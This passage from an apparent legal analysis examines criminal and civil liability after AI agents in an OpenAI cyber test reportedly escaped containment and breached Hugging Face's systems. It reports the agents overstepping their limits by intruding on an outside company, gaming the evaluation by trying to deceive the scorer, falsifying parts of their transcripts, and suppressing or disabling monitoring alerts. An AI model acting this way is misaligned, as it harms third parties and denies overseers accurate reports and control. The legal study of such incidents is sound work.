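|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information (section 1030(a)(2)) | "intentionally" accessing a computer without authorization | Obtaining information; no separate mental state | 1 year, or 5 in aggravated cases |
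| Intentional damage (section 1030(a)(5)(A)) | "knowingly" causing the transmission of a program, code or command | "intentionally" causing damage | 10 years, or more if someone is injured or killed |
| Reckless damage (section 1030(a)(5)(B)) | "intentionally" accessing a computer without authorization | "recklessly" causing damage | 5 years |
| Damage and loss (section 1030(a)(5)(C)) | "intentionally" accessing a computer without authorization | Causing damage and loss; no separate mental state | 1 year |

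Several elements would be easy to prove. The Act covers practically any computer connected to the internet. Hugging Face had not authorized the agents to enter its internal systems, and finding a user's credentials online does not give permission to use them. The agents also obtained private information.

Damage is a little less certain, because the Act defines it as impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system, and only copying a file may not do that. But the agents also altered a private code repository. Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines, replace its credentials and hire outside specialists, according to legal journalist Joe Patrice's commentary in Above the Law, *OpenAI's New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own*.

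A prosecutor's main difficulty would be proving that OpenAI acted "intentionally". Cohen and colleagues think the company could be liable under the reckless-damage offense. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI disregarded a known risk when it switched off safeguards on a highly capable model, asked it to exploit software flaws and left it a restricted connection to the outside world.

That argument addresses only the second half of the offense, recklessly causing damage. The first half requires intentional access. A hacker who enters a hospital's network out of curiosity and crashes a server may have been reckless about the crash, but he meant to enter the network. OpenAI could have been reckless about everything that followed from its test without anyone there intending to enter Hugging Face's computers. The damage-and-loss offense also requires intentional access, even though it requires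 no mental state for the damage.

The intentional-damage offense does not require access, but the defendant must have intended the damage. OpenAI's staff did not intend it, and even the agents' behavior provides little support for the charge. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

If Hugging Face sued under the CFAA, it would have to prove the same intentional access as a prosecutor, though by a lower standard of proof. Cohen and colleagues suggest that victims might sue on a theory of recklessness or foreseeability, but the Act lets them sue only over a violation of its terms. An ordinary negligence suit would be easier. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) explains that California law also generally prevents civil defendants from escaping liability solely because an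 AI system acted autonomously.

California's criminal law on computer access might favor prosecutors slightly more than the CFAA does. It applies to a person who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to access it. That wording fits a company running agents better than the CFAA's does. But a prosecutor would still need to prove knowledge, and OpenAI says it did not discover the intrusion until a week after it ended.

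### The Morris worm

The closest precedent is United States v. Morris (1991). In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a self-copying program, or worm, onto the early internet. He wanted to show weaknesses in computer security, and he designed the worm to spread widely without drawing attention.

Morris knew that too many copies would slow a computer down, so the worm checked whether a machine already had one. He worried that system administrators could stop the worm by making their machines falsely indicate that they had a copy, so he programmed it to copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check each machine, and computers at universities, military sites and medical research centers crashed or stopped responding. A friend helped him send out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was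 so congested that they arrived too late. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine.

On appeal, Morris argued that prosecutors should have had to prove he intended the damage. The Second Circuit held that, under the law at the time, "intentionally" applied only to the unauthorized access. Congress has since split the damage offense into three, but two of them still punish people who meant to enter a computer but not to harm it.

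Morris helps prosecutors in some ways. It shows that an experiment can be a crime even if the experimenter wants no damage, and that he can be responsible for what a program does after he loses control of it. OpenAI could not defend itself merely by showing that no employee typed the commands that reached Hugging Face. The court also rejected Morris's argument that he had only exceeded his existing access, because the worm exploited flaws in programs and guessed passwords to enter machines where he had no account.

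The comparison with Morris fails on intent, the element that matters most. Morris wrote his worm to enter other people's computers and misjudged what would happen once it was inside, whereas OpenAI tried to keep its agents out of other people's computers and wrongly thought its controls would work. Cohen and colleagues cite Morris because his worm spread without further direction, but he could be convicted despite that only because he had intended it to spread.

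The court's account of the law's history also favors OpenAI. In 1986, Congress changed the required mental state for access from "knowingly" to "intentionally", and a Senate committee explained that it wanted to exclude mistaken, inadvertent or careless access. A jury might well call OpenAI careless, but the committee did not want the law to cover carelessness.

Cohen and colleagues also cite Bowen v. Porsche Cars (2021), in which a federal judge in Georgia allowed a CFAA claim over a remote software update that unintentionally damaged a car. That case has the same limitation, because the carmaker meant to send the update to customers' cars.

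The comparison with Morris would hold only if OpenAI had sent the agents out deliberately. Suppose its researchers had connected the agents to the internet and told them to enter any company's systems that might hold useful answers, but not to break anything. If the agents had then crashed a server, the researchers would have been in much the same position as Morris.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Courts have begun to decide how the CFAA applies to AI agents in a dispute over online shopping. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser, Comet, whose assistant can buy things for the user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site, then sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and its California equivalent. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, reasoning that a customer's permission was not enough once Amazon had withdrawn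 its own.

The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on August 4, 2026. The assistant worked through the browser on the customer's computer. It sent screenshots to Perplexity's servers and received instructions back, but only the browser communicated with Amazon. The court concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. It noted that the CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which suggests a person, not an AI tool, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*. It also relied on the rule of lenity, because Amazon's reading of the statute could have made ordinary shoppers criminals.

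The full Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The lawsuit continues because the ruling concerned only the injunction and the evidence available at the time. In an amended complaint that month, Amazon alleged that Perplexity's own servers contradicted what the company had told the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). By December 1, the trial judge had dismissed parts of the complaint but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

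This ruling would protect OpenAI less than it protected Perplexity. OpenAI was testing its own agents on its own systems, so the access could not be attributed to an outside customer. If the access is attributed to the person who set the agent its task, that person worked for OpenAI. The Ninth Circuit also left open whether a company's control over an agent could, on different facts, amount to entering another company's servers. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, points out that this question will become more important as agents move from users' devices to their developers' servers, where OpenAI's agents were already running.

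But Perplexity's customers had asked the assistant to shop on Amazon, so somebody clearly intended the access. No one at OpenAI asked an agent to enter Hugging Face. Wu proposes that courts ask on whose behalf an agent was acting. Under this test, an agent doing what its user asked would normally share the user's right to enter a site, unless the developer used the visit for its own purposes. The test works well for shopping, but it is less helpful when agents abandon their assigned task and break into a company that nobody had named. Wu also argues that the intent must belong to a human, because current AI systems do not have intentions as people do.

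The appeals judges raised the same problem at oral argument. Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a news report carried by Stockopedia. He also said that Congress had not written the 1986 law with AI in mind. The court did not have to answer his question, because it decided that the customer was the one accessing Amazon.

### Intent and willful blindness among OpenAI's staff

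The most conventional prosecution would require that an employee intended the agents to enter another company's computers. Prosecutors could then use section 2(b) of Title 18, which punishes anyone who willfully causes an act that would be a crime if he did it himself. The agent would be the employee's tool, and respondeat superior would extend the employee's guilt to OpenAI. The law firm Alston & Bird expects courts to treat a deliberate attack through an AI agent much like any other hacking.

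OpenAI says its models' actions were unintended, and its public account fits that claim. Staff tried to isolate the agents, tightened the restrictions after July 5 and began shutting down the test once they understood what had happened. The case would change considerably if a message showed that someone had watched the agents enter Hugging Face on July 11 and let them continue.

Without such a message, prosecutors might argue willful blindness if someone thought it very likely that agents were breaking into outside systems and deliberately avoided finding out. The May and June warnings would help prosecutors because they show that staff knew agents could reach the internet and were attacking internal systems. But responders investigated both the June and July alerts, and shut down the compromised service after the second. Although they missed how serious the problem was, they were not avoiding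 the facts.

The knowledge was also spread across the company. One team saw the notes in May, on-call staff handled the June alert, and responders dealt with the takeover in July. Even if a court let a prosecutor combine what they knew, it would not amount to advance knowledge of an attack on Hugging Face.

Showing willful blindness would also prove only knowledge, but the CFAA's access offenses require intent. Such proof would be more useful under California's law, which requires knowledge.

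### Treating an agent as an employee

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, has proposed a way to hold a company liable when no employee is guilty. As Slabe describes it, when a company controls an AI system and benefits from what it does, the law should treat the system's conduct as the company's own, in effect counting the system as an employee. Courts would infer the company's mental state from patterns of harmful conduct.

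On this approach, OpenAI would have accessed Hugging Face's servers because its agents did. A prosecutor could argue that the access was intentional, since about 700 agents worked toward it for days and many continued after recognizing that it was wrong. The word "whoever" in the CFAA would include OpenAI, because the statute's definition of a person includes companies.

Control and benefit would both be open to dispute. OpenAI ran the agents on its own computers and could shut them down, but the breach happened because they had escaped its restrictions. A company benefits from testing its models but gains nothing from a score an agent got by cheating. The agents were trying to deceive OpenAI's own scorer, much like an employee who falsifies results to fool his employer. Under respondeat superior, such disloyalty can protect the company from liability.

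Another of Slabe's objections is that if the agents' acts simply become the company's, the quality of its safeguards has no bearing on guilt, so a developer that built strong barriers could be as guilty as one that built none. The same is true of crimes by human employees, although prosecutors consider a company's compliance program when deciding whether to charge it. Slabe also doubts that a pattern of conduct would be easy to prove. OpenAI gave the independent investigators more than a thousand full transcripts, and a prosecutor could demand the rest. But the agents had learned to falsify parts of their records. Wijk and colleagues found small alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, and a defense lawyer would raise this.

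No US court has adopted Diamantis's proposal. If a judge did so in a case about the July breach, the new rule would apply to past conduct, and OpenAI could argue that it had no fair notice. Congress could avoid that problem by changing the law for future breaches. Slabe would prefer that Congress instead create the offense he proposes, failing to prevent harm.

### The disagreement over prosecution

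Patrice asks why OpenAI should escape punishment for something that would send a person to prison. He points out that prosecutors have used the CFAA aggressively for much less serious conduct. Aaron Swartz, a programmer and activist, faced 13 felony counts for downloading academic articles in bulk, and died before trial. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the attorney general to prioritize enforcing the CFAA against people who use AI to break into computers.

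Patrice nevertheless thinks OpenAI and its staff have a very good defense. Developers routinely switch off safeguards to measure what a model can do, which he compares to a crash test. OpenAI did not tell the models to attack Hugging Face and clearly meant to contain them. The harsh case against Swartz does not help a prosecutor prove intent here, because Swartz meant to download the articles. The president's order does not help either, because it sets an enforcement priority but does not change the elements of the crime.

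Alston & Bird's advisory, published on July 30, also identifies intent as the main obstacle. It concludes that a CFAA conviction would be difficult if an agent did something that neither its developer nor its operator could reasonably have anticipated. But it assumes that there had been no similar incidents, and says that ignored warnings, disabled safety controls or excessive permissions could affect the result. OpenAI reported the May, June and July warnings four weeks later. Those warnings make it harder to call the breach unforeseeable, though foreseeability matters more for recklessness and negligence than for intent.

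Slabe notes that Hugging Face worked with OpenAI to repair the damage and had not sued by late August, which made commercial sense for a smaller company that depends on others in the industry. Prosecutors do not need a victim's consent, but a reluctant victim would make the case harder to try. State attorneys general have demanded information from OpenAI, with Alabama relying on its consumer-protection laws.

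According to Patrice, Hugging Face contacted law enforcement after detecting the intrusion and before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. Federal investigators usually keep criminal inquiries confidential until prosecutors bring charges, so the lack of a public announcement would not show that prosecutors had examined the breach and found no crime.

### A later intrusion, after notice

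The July breach put every developer on notice that agents can escape a test and attack a real company. *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), a commentary by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, suggests that the next organization will find it harder to plead ignorance or claim that it could not have foreseen the consequences. That is clearly true in a negligence suit. The breach would also help a prosecutor prove recklessness, since there would be little doubt that the developer knew of the risk.

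Notice is weaker evidence of intentional access. A developer that knows its agents might escape and builds better barriers does not intend to access anyone's computers if those barriers fail. OpenAI's response would help it in such a case. By July 25 it had disabled the test, cut agents off from the service they had exploited and stopped all work with the research model.

The answer might be different if a developer kept running the same test on the same model with the same weak barriers, and agents broke into outside companies each time. At some point the staff would be practically certain that the next run would lead to another break-in. Federal law sometimes requires only that a defendant knew the consequences of an act, not that he wanted them. In United States v. United States Gypsum (1978), a criminal price-fixing case, the Supreme Court held that a defendant could be guilty if he knew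 the probable effects of his conduct on competition, even if he did not aim to cause them. A prosecutor could argue for a similar reading of "intentionally" in the CFAA. The developer would reply that Gypsum concerned antitrust law and that Congress chose the word "intentionally" to exclude careless access. No court has decided whether knowledge is enough in a case involving AI agents.

A manager who learns of an intrusion while it is happening would be at greater legal risk. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after seeing agents probe the company's own network. If a later alert showed a manager that agents were inside another company's servers, and he kept the test running because the results were valuable, a jury could reasonably find that he intended the unauthorized access from that moment, even if the first entry was an accident. He could also be guilty of reckless damage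 if a server then failed.

Developers might also try not to learn about such incidents. Anthropic found its three intrusions only because it went back through its records after OpenAI's disclosure. A company that never conducts such a review is probably not willfully blind, but one that orders staff to delete the logs or cancel a review they had started might be. The order could not make an earlier accidental intrusion intentional, but it would be evidence of what the company knew when it ran its next test. Deleting the logs to obstruct federal investigators would be a separate crime.

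## Civil enforcement over safety claims and testing: California v. OpenAI

The July breach has led to a civil suit against OpenAI but, so far, no public criminal charge. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court. According to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*, this was the first suit by a state specifically over the agents' attacks. Bonta is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), a civil statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers or disturbs a whole community. He does not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended the agents to enter Hugging Face's servers, the element most likely to defeat a CFAA prosecution.

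### What California alleges

The case resembles the hypothetical developer's because the state objects both to a dangerous practice and to what the company told the public about it. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments strong enough to contain them. The state calls these assurances misleading and says OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its barriers were too weak for the models it was developing.

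On testing, the state alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be unpredictable and ran them in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment". It says OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. In a criminal case, which of the two happened could decide the verdict, since ignoring a sign suggests recklessness and missing it suggests negligence at most. In this civil case, Bonta may not need to prove which it was.

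The state also says that OpenAI learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI says that it traced the attack to its agents on its own and then told Hugging Face.

Bonta also cites two later disclosures by OpenAI. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Both disclosures support Bonta's argument that a court should control how the company tests models in future, though neither proves what OpenAI knew in July.

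The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta has described the breach more loosely as "only one of 80 known incidents". An agent could get around a restriction without reaching another company's computers, so the number alone does not show how much harm the agents did.

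Bonta says he cannot give a fuller account because OpenAI has obstructed his investigation. His office subpoenaed the company in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The state alleges OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions. The company says it will keep working with Bonta's office.

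METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on prompts to restrain them, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). If OpenAI did the same, it could argue that its testing was no less careful than its competitors'. That would not excuse a misleading statement about its own controls, and the state could still ask whether OpenAI had promised the public something better.

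The allegations are unproven. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* mentions no step in court beyond the filing, and no ruling had become public by early December. OpenAI could challenge the legal theories early through a demurrer, a California motion in which the judge decides whether the alleged facts, if true, would break the law.

### The three branches of the UCL

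Bonta can win under the UCL by proving that a business practice was unlawful, unfair or fraudulent.

Under the "unlawful" branch, a business practice that violates another law can also violate the UCL, as the California Supreme Court explained in Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular (1999). The other law can be almost any federal, state or local law, including a criminal statute. In a UCL case, the attorney general has to prove the violation only by the lower civil standard, and the company faces a court order and penalties instead of a conviction.

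California would still have to prove every element of any law it borrowed. If it borrowed its own computer-access crime, it would have to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. The other two branches do not require this proof.

The "fraudulent" branch has little in common with criminal fraud. The state must show that members of the public are likely to be deceived. It does not have to show that the company intended to deceive them, or that anyone believed the statement or lost money. OpenAI could argue that some of its assurances were too vague to deceive anyone. That argument would work better for a promise of "appropriate safeguards" than for a claim of constant oversight, which the state can check against the company's records.

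OpenAI might also claim First Amendment protection for its public statements on safety. Nike made this argument after an activist, Marc Kasky, sued it under the UCL over press releases and letters defending working conditions in the factories that made its shoes. In 2002 the California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 against Nike. It treated the statements as commercial speech because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to potential customers. The state can regulate commercial speech that is misleading. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case without resolving the question, and the parties settled. OpenAI's descriptions of its test controls are also factual claims about its own operations, but predictions about the future of AI would have stronger protection.

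A practice can be "unfair" even if it is neither illegal nor deceptive. California courts disagree about how to judge unfairness in consumer cases. Some weigh the practice's harm against its usefulness, others require a link to a policy expressed in a specific law, and others use the federal test for unfairness. If the court weighs harm against usefulness, OpenAI can argue that developers need to remove safeguards to learn what a model can do. The state's best reply would be that testing the model did not require such weak barriers.

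### Public nuisance

Under California law, a public nuisance is one that affects a community or a considerable number of people at once, and the interference must be substantial and unreasonable. According to IBTimes UK, Bonta argues that unsafe testing has too little social value to justify the danger it creates for companies, public bodies and people online.

The best California precedent for a broad nuisance claim is People v. ConAgra (2017), in which a state appeals court upheld the liability of three companies for promoting lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier, when they knew it was dangerous. The court limited the remedy to houses built before 1951, and the companies later settled for $305 million. The decision shows that a nuisance claim can cover a danger that a company has spread to thousands of properties it does not own.

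Other courts have resisted this use of nuisance law. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because nuisance law had traditionally dealt with the use of land and public resources, not the sale of lawful products. That ruling does not bind California courts. Bonta can also distinguish it, because he objects to tests that OpenAI runs itself, whereas a drug company no longer controls its pills after selling them.

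A cyberattack on particular organizations is not obviously an injury to the general public, so he needs to show a continuing danger to many others. Evidence of similar incidents after July would strengthen his case, and evidence that OpenAI's new barriers work would weaken it.

### What OpenAI could have to pay or change

The state seeks court orders on future conduct, the return of money obtained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The two named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the business it controls.

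The total depends on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 loss-of-control incidents were one violation, the maximum would be $200,000 per defendant, a trivial amount for OpenAI. Misleading statements could cost much more, because courts can count each time a company made one to the public as a separate violation. In People v. Johnson & Johnson (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 per violation, and the appeals court left roughly 240,000 violations standing. It struck out others because no evidence showed what the company's salespeople had said to doctors. Bonta would similarly need evidence of how often OpenAI's assurances reached people.

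The UCL does not provide damages, so Hugging Face would have to bring its own suit to recover its losses. A court order could matter more to OpenAI than the penalties if it restricted how the company tests its most capable models. The order would have to be specific. In LabMD v. FTC (2018), a federal appeals court set aside an order that required a medical laboratory to maintain a "reasonable" data-security program, because the order did not specify what the laboratory had to do. An order to test AI models "safely" would have the same weakness.

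### Alabama, Delaware and a suit against the industry

Alabama's investigation also rests on consumer-protection law. Its attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed OpenAI in August to find out whether the company's failure to secure the test violated that law, according to *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* (Kanchwala, 2026). Marshall and 14 other attorneys general had already demanded that OpenAI keep its records of the incident and stop its internal cyber tests. A demand letter is not a court order, so ignoring the request to stop testing would not in itself break the law.

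Delaware has subpoenaed OpenAI a year after approving its for-profit restructuring, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026). The state's attorney general supervises charities incorporated there, including the OpenAI Foundation, and had agreed not to oppose the restructuring after the company accepted conditions on safety and governance. That supervisory power is the most likely basis for the inquiry. If so, Delaware could investigate whether OpenAI kept its commitments even if no consumer was misled.

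Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, have drafted a UCL complaint against the developers Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups ask for an injunction, arguing that the companies cannot reliably control their models. Unlike the attorney general, a private plaintiff under the UCL must have lost money or property. The California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organization can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter the practice it is suing over, so the groups may be able to sue without having been hacked.

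They rely partly on the companies' own warnings, whereas Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public its testing was safe. They cite, for example, Anthropic's November filing for a share sale, in which the company warns that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. A company that warns people honestly is less likely to have deceived them. But the warning also shows that it knew of the danger, which could help a plaintiff argue that continuing was unfair.

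### The Federal Trade Commission Act

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act is the closest federal equivalent of the UCL. It prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it through civil cases. Private parties cannot sue under it.

A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices about a product. The FTC does not have to prove intent. Under its 1983 policy statement, it presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve health or safety are material. A company can try to rebut the presumption.

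A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, if they cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The words "likely to cause" allow the FTC to act before anyone is hurt.

A hacker's involvement does not necessarily protect the company. In FTC v. Wyndham (2015), hackers had broken into a hotel chain's computers three times and stolen payment data from more than 619,000 customers. The chain argued that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when criminals attack it. A federal appeals court let the FTC's case proceed, reasoning that a company can be liable for foreseeable harm even if someone else causes it more directly. But those victims were the chain's own customers, whereas a hacker using an AI model may injure people who have never dealt with its developer.

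The FTC has also become more cautious about treating an AI tool as unfair because people might misuse it. In 2024 it settled a case against Rytr, whose software could write detailed consumer reviews that users might post as genuine. In December 2025, under new leadership, the agency set aside the resulting order, concluding that the complaint had not established a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation. An AI developer that had said nothing false about a model would cite that decision if the FTC tried to punish it for releasing the model.

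The FTC can obtain an injunction more easily than money. In AMG Capital Management v. FTC (2021), the agency had won nearly $1.3 billion from a payday-lending business, but the Supreme Court unanimously held that the provision it had used authorizes injunctions, not repayment. The FTC can still obtain refunds by other routes, for instance by winning an administrative case and then proving that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. It generally cannot collect civil penalties for a company's first violation of section 5, but it can if the company later violates an FTC order.

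### Evolv

The FTC's case against Evolv Technologies shows what these limits mean for a company that exaggerates an AI product's safety performance. Evolv sold AI-powered weapons scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals. In November 2024, the FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed the scanners would detect all weapons while ignoring harmless items such as laptops and water bottles. According to the agency, a school's scanner missed a seven-inch knife in October 2022 that someone then used to stab a student. When the school made its scanners more sensitive, the false alarm rate rose to about 50%.

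Evolv settled the case without admitting wrongdoing or paying a penalty. The settlement barred the company from making unsupported claims about its scanners' performance and required it to let certain schools cancel their multiyear contracts.

The case concerned what Evolv said about its weapons scanners, not whether they met a minimum standard. Evolv could have lawfully sold the same machines if it had described their limits accurately. The case differs from the hypothetical one because a school buys a scanner to find weapons, so the detection rate is central to the purchase, while a subscriber to an AI model may care much less about its cyber tests.

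### The FTC's 2026 inquiry

An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on September 30, 2026, that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the investigation concerned AI safety and had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It therefore seems broader than that one incident, but this does not show which practices the FTC suspects are unlawful, and an investigation is not an accusation. FTC investigations are usually confidential, so outsiders may not learn the legal theory unless the FTC files a case or a company discloses a demand for information.

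### California's SB 53

SB 53 imposes duties written specifically for AI developers. It has applied since January 2026 to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, but its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of those risks.

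The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its framework. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless mistake can still break the law. Large developers face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek.

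To count as "catastrophic," the risk must be that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

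Whether a developer has violated SB 53 can depend on how its own framework is worded. In an early dispute, in February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" risk in cybersecurity. The group said OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI denied violating the law. It said those safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, but acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The allegation remains unproven. If a court accepted OpenAI's reading, developers would have an incentive to write their frameworks loosely, because SB 53 holds them to their own promises and sets few standards of its own.

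### Was the breach reportable?

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The Hugging Face breach may not have been reportable, as Arnold and Llerena have argued, because of how the statute defines a critical safety incident.

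Stealing or tampering with a model's weights, or losing control of a model, counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another kind of incident requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred. Nobody died or suffered a known physical injury in the breach, and the known damage was far below $1 billion.

That leaves incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents altered some of their records and tried to trick its scorer. But the deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception, so a regulator could argue that the first condition was met. The second condition is more open to dispute. Hundreds of agents attacked a real company, which suggests a greater danger to the public,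 but they used deception mainly to pass a test.

OpenAI told the public about the breach one day after tracing it to its agents, so the gap in the reporting rule did not keep this incident secret. The gap could matter more for a developer that discovers a similar intrusion and prefers to say nothing.

The gap also helps explain why Bonta might prefer older laws. His suit brings claims under the UCL and for public nuisance, neither of which requires a catastrophe. His allegation that OpenAI broke its internal policies could also support an SB 53 claim if those policies were part of its published framework. A violation of SB 53 could then serve as the unlawful practice in a UCL case.

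### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it largely follows SB 53 in requiring developers to publish frameworks and banning false statements, but it gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Another state measure, Illinois SB 315, also targets frontier developers.

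A developer usually publishes one safety document for the whole country, so a false statement in it could lead to claims in several states. But if other states copy California's definition of a critical safety incident, their laws won't require developers to report the incidents that definition excludes, even if they set shorter reporting deadlines.

### The hypothetical developer under each law

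The developer has released a model with weak safeguards and falsely claimed that, in testing, the model could not carry out a damaging cyberattack even when jailbroken.

| | The false test result | The release with weak safeguards | Usual financial exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCL | Fraudulent if likely to deceive the public | Possibly unfair, or unlawful if it breaks another law | Up to $2,500 per violation, plus repayment |
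| Public nuisance | Mainly evidence that the company knew of the danger | Covered if it unreasonably endangers the community | The cost of removing the danger |
| FTC Act | Deceptive if material to consumers | Unfair if the likely injury meets all three conditions | Usually no penalty for a first violation |
| SB 53 | Covered if it concerns catastrophic risk or the company's framework | Covered if the release breaks the framework | Up to $1 million per violation |

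The false result fits most easily under the UCL's fraudulent branch. The claim is specific, concerns the company's own product, and contradicts its own evaluation. The attorney general does not need to show that the company was after subscribers' money, a requirement that weakened the wire fraud case based on the system card. He also does not need to identify an employee who both knew the true results and helped write the claim, because an honest mistake is just as likely to deceive readers.

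The FTC would have a similar advantage on materiality. Because the claim is express and concerns safety, the agency could presume that it mattered to subscribers, and the developer would have to produce evidence that it didn't matter. A business that bought the model for its security team would be a better example of an injured customer than a subscriber who used it to plan trips.

SB 53 may not cover the false result, even though it seems the obvious law to use. Bullock and Arnold's evaluators predicted tens of millions of dollars in damage, far below the law's $1 billion threshold. They also thought an attack could cripple critical infrastructure, which might injure more than 50 people. To rely on those injuries, the attorney general would have to prove that they were a foreseeable and material risk. Even then, an attack closely directed by a human user might not count as one carried out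 "without meaningful human oversight". The attorney general would have a simpler case if the developer had promised in its framework not to release a model with this level of cyber ability until its safeguards had passed a test, and then released it anyway.

If the developer had instead said nothing about the tests, the FTC and the attorney general would have a weaker deception case, although an omission can still be deceptive if it makes other statements misleading. SB 53 could then matter more, because it requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. If the cyber danger was serious enough to meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk, a large developer could not satisfy that requirement by staying silent.

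The release itself is less certain to be unlawful. A regulator could call it unfair because a hospital or its patients could not reasonably avoid an attack, and the company could have reduced the danger with better safeguards. The developer would point to the model's benefits for millions of lawful users. It would also cite In re Firearm Cases (2005), in which a California appeals court rejected UCL and nuisance claims against gun manufacturers because the plaintiffs had not connected the companies' sales practices to how criminals got their guns. If the evaluation predicted the method of attack that a hacker later used, it would help the regulator answer that argument.

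A civil case over the release would still avoid much of what makes a homicide charge difficult. The regulator would not have to wait for someone to die, or prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a particular executive consciously disregarded the risk. It could ask a court to require better safeguards while the danger still existed. But a company with billions of dollars in revenue might face only an order to stop making the claim, as Evolv did, and no executive could go to prison for violating the UCL or section 5.

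## Protection for employees who report lawbreaking: OpenAI's exit agreements and the Figure AI lawsuit

Regulators can act on a false safety claim only after they learn the truth, and the people best placed to tell them usually work for the company. In May 2024, the news site Vox revealed that employees leaving OpenAI risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned, unless they signed an agreement not to disparage it.

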